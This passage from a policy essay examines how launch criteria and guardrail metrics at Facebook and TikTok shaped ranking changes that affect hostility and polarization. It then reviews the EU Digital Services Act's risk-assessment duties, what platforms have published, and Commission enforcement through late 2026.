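That condition is hard for an effective fix to meet because arguments between users earn points. Suppose hostile posts produce 5% of MSI points and a fix removes half of those posts. If the replacement posts earn half as many points, total MSI falls by 1.25%. The launch then depends on whether managers consider a 1.25% drop material, however much hostility the fix removes.

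In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had decided that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He also said that people will exploit any algorithm, and that the integrity team exists to find and limit such problems.

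Facebook rejected the broader accusation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a spokesman, who pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He was right about the history, but Facebook's staff had made a narrower claim, that the change rewarded anger and led publishers and parties to produce more of it. The documents support that claim fairly well. They contain no measurement of how the change affected users' feelings towards other parties. Germano and colleagues found survey evidence consistent with their model, but it is indirect.

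For the period after launch, the record fits the case where Facebook's staff found a problem and much of the change stayed. Managers acted on part of the problem, and the harm they left in place was an increase in divisive and false content rather than a proven increase in polarization. Someone who valued the extra contact between friends might have defended the trade-off, which would have been easier to judge if Facebook had published its results on both the contact and the harm.

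### Launch criteria and guardrails

A launch criterion is a rule for deciding whether a test result is good enough to release a change. It usually combines a target metric, which the change should improve, with guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen by more than a set amount. Targets also affect which changes engineers propose, because a team that has to increase the number of comments will look for changes that do so. In his answer to Stepanov, Zuckerberg treated MSI as a guardrail metric, which counted against the fix.

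TikTok has used guardrails in a similar way. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examines internal documents from US lawsuits over harm to minors. TikTok's leaders initially allowed new screen-time tools only if they cut use by no more than 5%. The heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, and 5% of 242 minutes is about 12 minutes. One employee warned that the tools could reduce advertising revenue. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' case, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Still, the documents show that a company can set a numerical limit for a side effect and check it in an A/B test.

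A guardrail for polarization would work the same way, but Instagram's engineers, Hagey and Horwitz, and Chapman and Steinberg do not mention one among the criteria they describe. Some companies may have one privately, since they publish few of their criteria, but there are several reasons to expect such guardrails to be rare.

There is no agreed measure of polarization. Issue polarization, affective polarization and hostile content can rise or fall independently, and researchers also disagree about causes. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes continuing scientific uncertainty about how false information online affects political views, if it does at all. A company that chose the feeling thermometer would face reasonable objections from people who preferred another measure.

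Survey data are also noisy, so engineers must choose between letting harmful changes through and blocking harmless ones. Suppose they have 60,000 survey answers for each version and want to stop any change that adds 0.01 SD of hostility. If they block a change only when hostility is significantly higher, they will let through 59% of the changes that add 0.01 SD. If they instead require the test to rule out an increase of 0.01 SD, they will block 59% of the changes that have no effect. With 157,000 answers per version, each error rate falls to 20%. Neither rule would detect an effect that reaches users of both versions equally.

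Companies that measure hostility also risk being accused of political bias. In June 2018, senior Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about its algorithm changes. Brad Parscale, who had run digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and pro-Trump videos. If a hostility classifier flagged one party's posts more often than the other's, that party's supporters would probably make a similar accusation, even if the classifier were accurate.

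The commercial cost of reducing hostile posts is less certain. Users may comment less, but the reranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement. The risk of disclosure may be a bigger deterrent, since surveying users about hostility creates documents that journalists and courts can later obtain. Facebook's research became public in that way. There is no direct evidence, however, that any company has avoided measuring polarization for this reason.

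### What the Digital Services Act requires

European Union law partly determines which risks the largest platforms and search engines assess. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, including risks from their algorithms. The four categories are illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and public health and minors.

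| Article | Main duties that bear on recommender tests |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess these risks at least once a year, and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on them; consider how the recommender's design influences the risks |
| 35 | Adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include testing and adapting the recommender |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit at least once a year |
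| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data; explain to regulators, on request, how the recommender works and how the company tests it |

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't mention polarization. A platform could reasonably treat it as a risk to civic discourse, but it would have to choose its own definition and measure. The Act also sets no minimum sample size or length for a test. A company could therefore run a two-week experiment that had almost no chance of detecting a change in attitudes and report that it had found no problem. Regulators could object that such an assessment was not diligent, but they would need to know how the company had designed the test, which Article 40 allows them to ask.

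The duty to assess before deployment depends on what counts as a "critical impact". Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its feed, one of the largest it had ever made, would be a strong candidate. A small change to the weight on replies probably would not be, and it may not count as a new function. If ten small changes each added 0.01 SD of hostility, the company might not have to assess any of them before launch. The yearly assessment should still cover their combined effect if the company measures it.

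Platforms must keep the supporting documents for three years, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. An investigator would need these documents to find out whether a test missed an effect, nobody measured it, or staff ignored it. Three years is long enough for most investigations, but if an effect builds up over many years, the records of the original launch may be gone before anyone notices it.

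Article 40 also provides for outside checks. A researcher could, for example, request data on how often a new version displayed hostile posts in each country. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* explains that in 2025 the EU prepared a portal for requesting non-public data and agreed on common ways to vet researchers. However, researchers can't get survey data that a platform never collected, such as how users felt about other parties.

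### What platforms have published

The published assessments contain little information about tests of recommenders. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, found that in the first round platforms did not properly examine the role of their design and gave too little detail about data, metrics and methods. Platforms released their next reports in November 2025. Chapman and Steinberg, who focus on minors, conclude that the first two years of assessments lacked metrics for judging whether safety measures worked.

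Meta's 2025 reports for Facebook and Instagram treat recommenders as an "influencing factor" that can affect many risks. The company says it doesn't amplify low-quality or objectionable posts, and it lets users adjust how much political content it recommends. Most of its figures count enforcement actions, such as the 6.8 million posts Facebook removed in three months under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Readers can't tell from these counts how common such posts were or whether a ranking change made them more common.

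TikTok's report comes closer to describing a test of its recommender, though it covers repeated exposure rather than political division. It describes "dispersion" models that avoid showing a user a series of similar videos on themes that may become harmful through repetition. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that the report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. The report also gives little information about how the company examined what users saw after a first video, such as whether similar videos kept coming or became more extreme.

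TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so those removals are not evidence that dispersion works. TikTok also states that 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025, about 2% of the 135.9 million monthly users it reports there. That figure measures use of the tool but not its effect on people's feeds.

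These analyses do not establish whether any platform tests ranking changes for effects on civic discourse. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, as TikTok's detailed experiments on screen time suggest. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to use long holdouts as a standard tool in their risk assessments, and to publish in those assessments the metrics they use to judge recommender teams. Publishing the metrics would be the easier first step, and would at least reveal when nobody had measured polarization.

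Official judgments have been more favorable. The EU's first overview of systemic risks found "massive risks" but considered platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The overview relied on data from the platforms, so it could not confirm that their safeguards worked where the platforms had not measured the results.

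### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, had fined three of them by 6 November 2026. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, and it fined the shopping platforms Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million in 2026. None of these fines was for a recommender's effect on politics. The AliExpress decision concerned illegal products (Chapman, 2026, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*). In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

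The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta come closer to addressing recommenders, though its findings are still preliminary. In February 2026 it objected to TikTok's "addictive" design, and in July it made a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn in 2025.

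On 6 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* added that TikTok had failed to deal properly with "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more and more of whatever a user shows interest in. The finding concerns videos about sadness, isolation and body image, but it also matters for political content because the Commission is treating harm from a sequence of recommendations as something a platform must assess, even when each video is acceptable by itself. A similar case about hostile posts would be harder to prove because the measured effects on attitudes have been small.

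The investigation into X's recommender, which began in December 2023, is the most relevant to polarization. In January 2026 the European Commission extended it to cover all systemic risks from the recommender, including those from X's switch to a system based on its AI model, Grok, according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. A parallel investigation covers the Grok features that let users create and alter images on X. In that case, the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before deployment, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), so the case will test how much force the duty in Article 34 has.

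*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the Act over sexual images of children, where illegality is clearest, it will struggle with more contested harms. The US government is also pressing the EU to scale back enforcement.

The Commission had not announced a decision on X's recommender by early November 2026. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues offers some evidence for such a case, since X's algorithm shifted some users' political opinions, though not their affective polarization. Neither the experiment nor the wording of Article 34 can settle whether a shift in opinions counts as harm to civic discourse.
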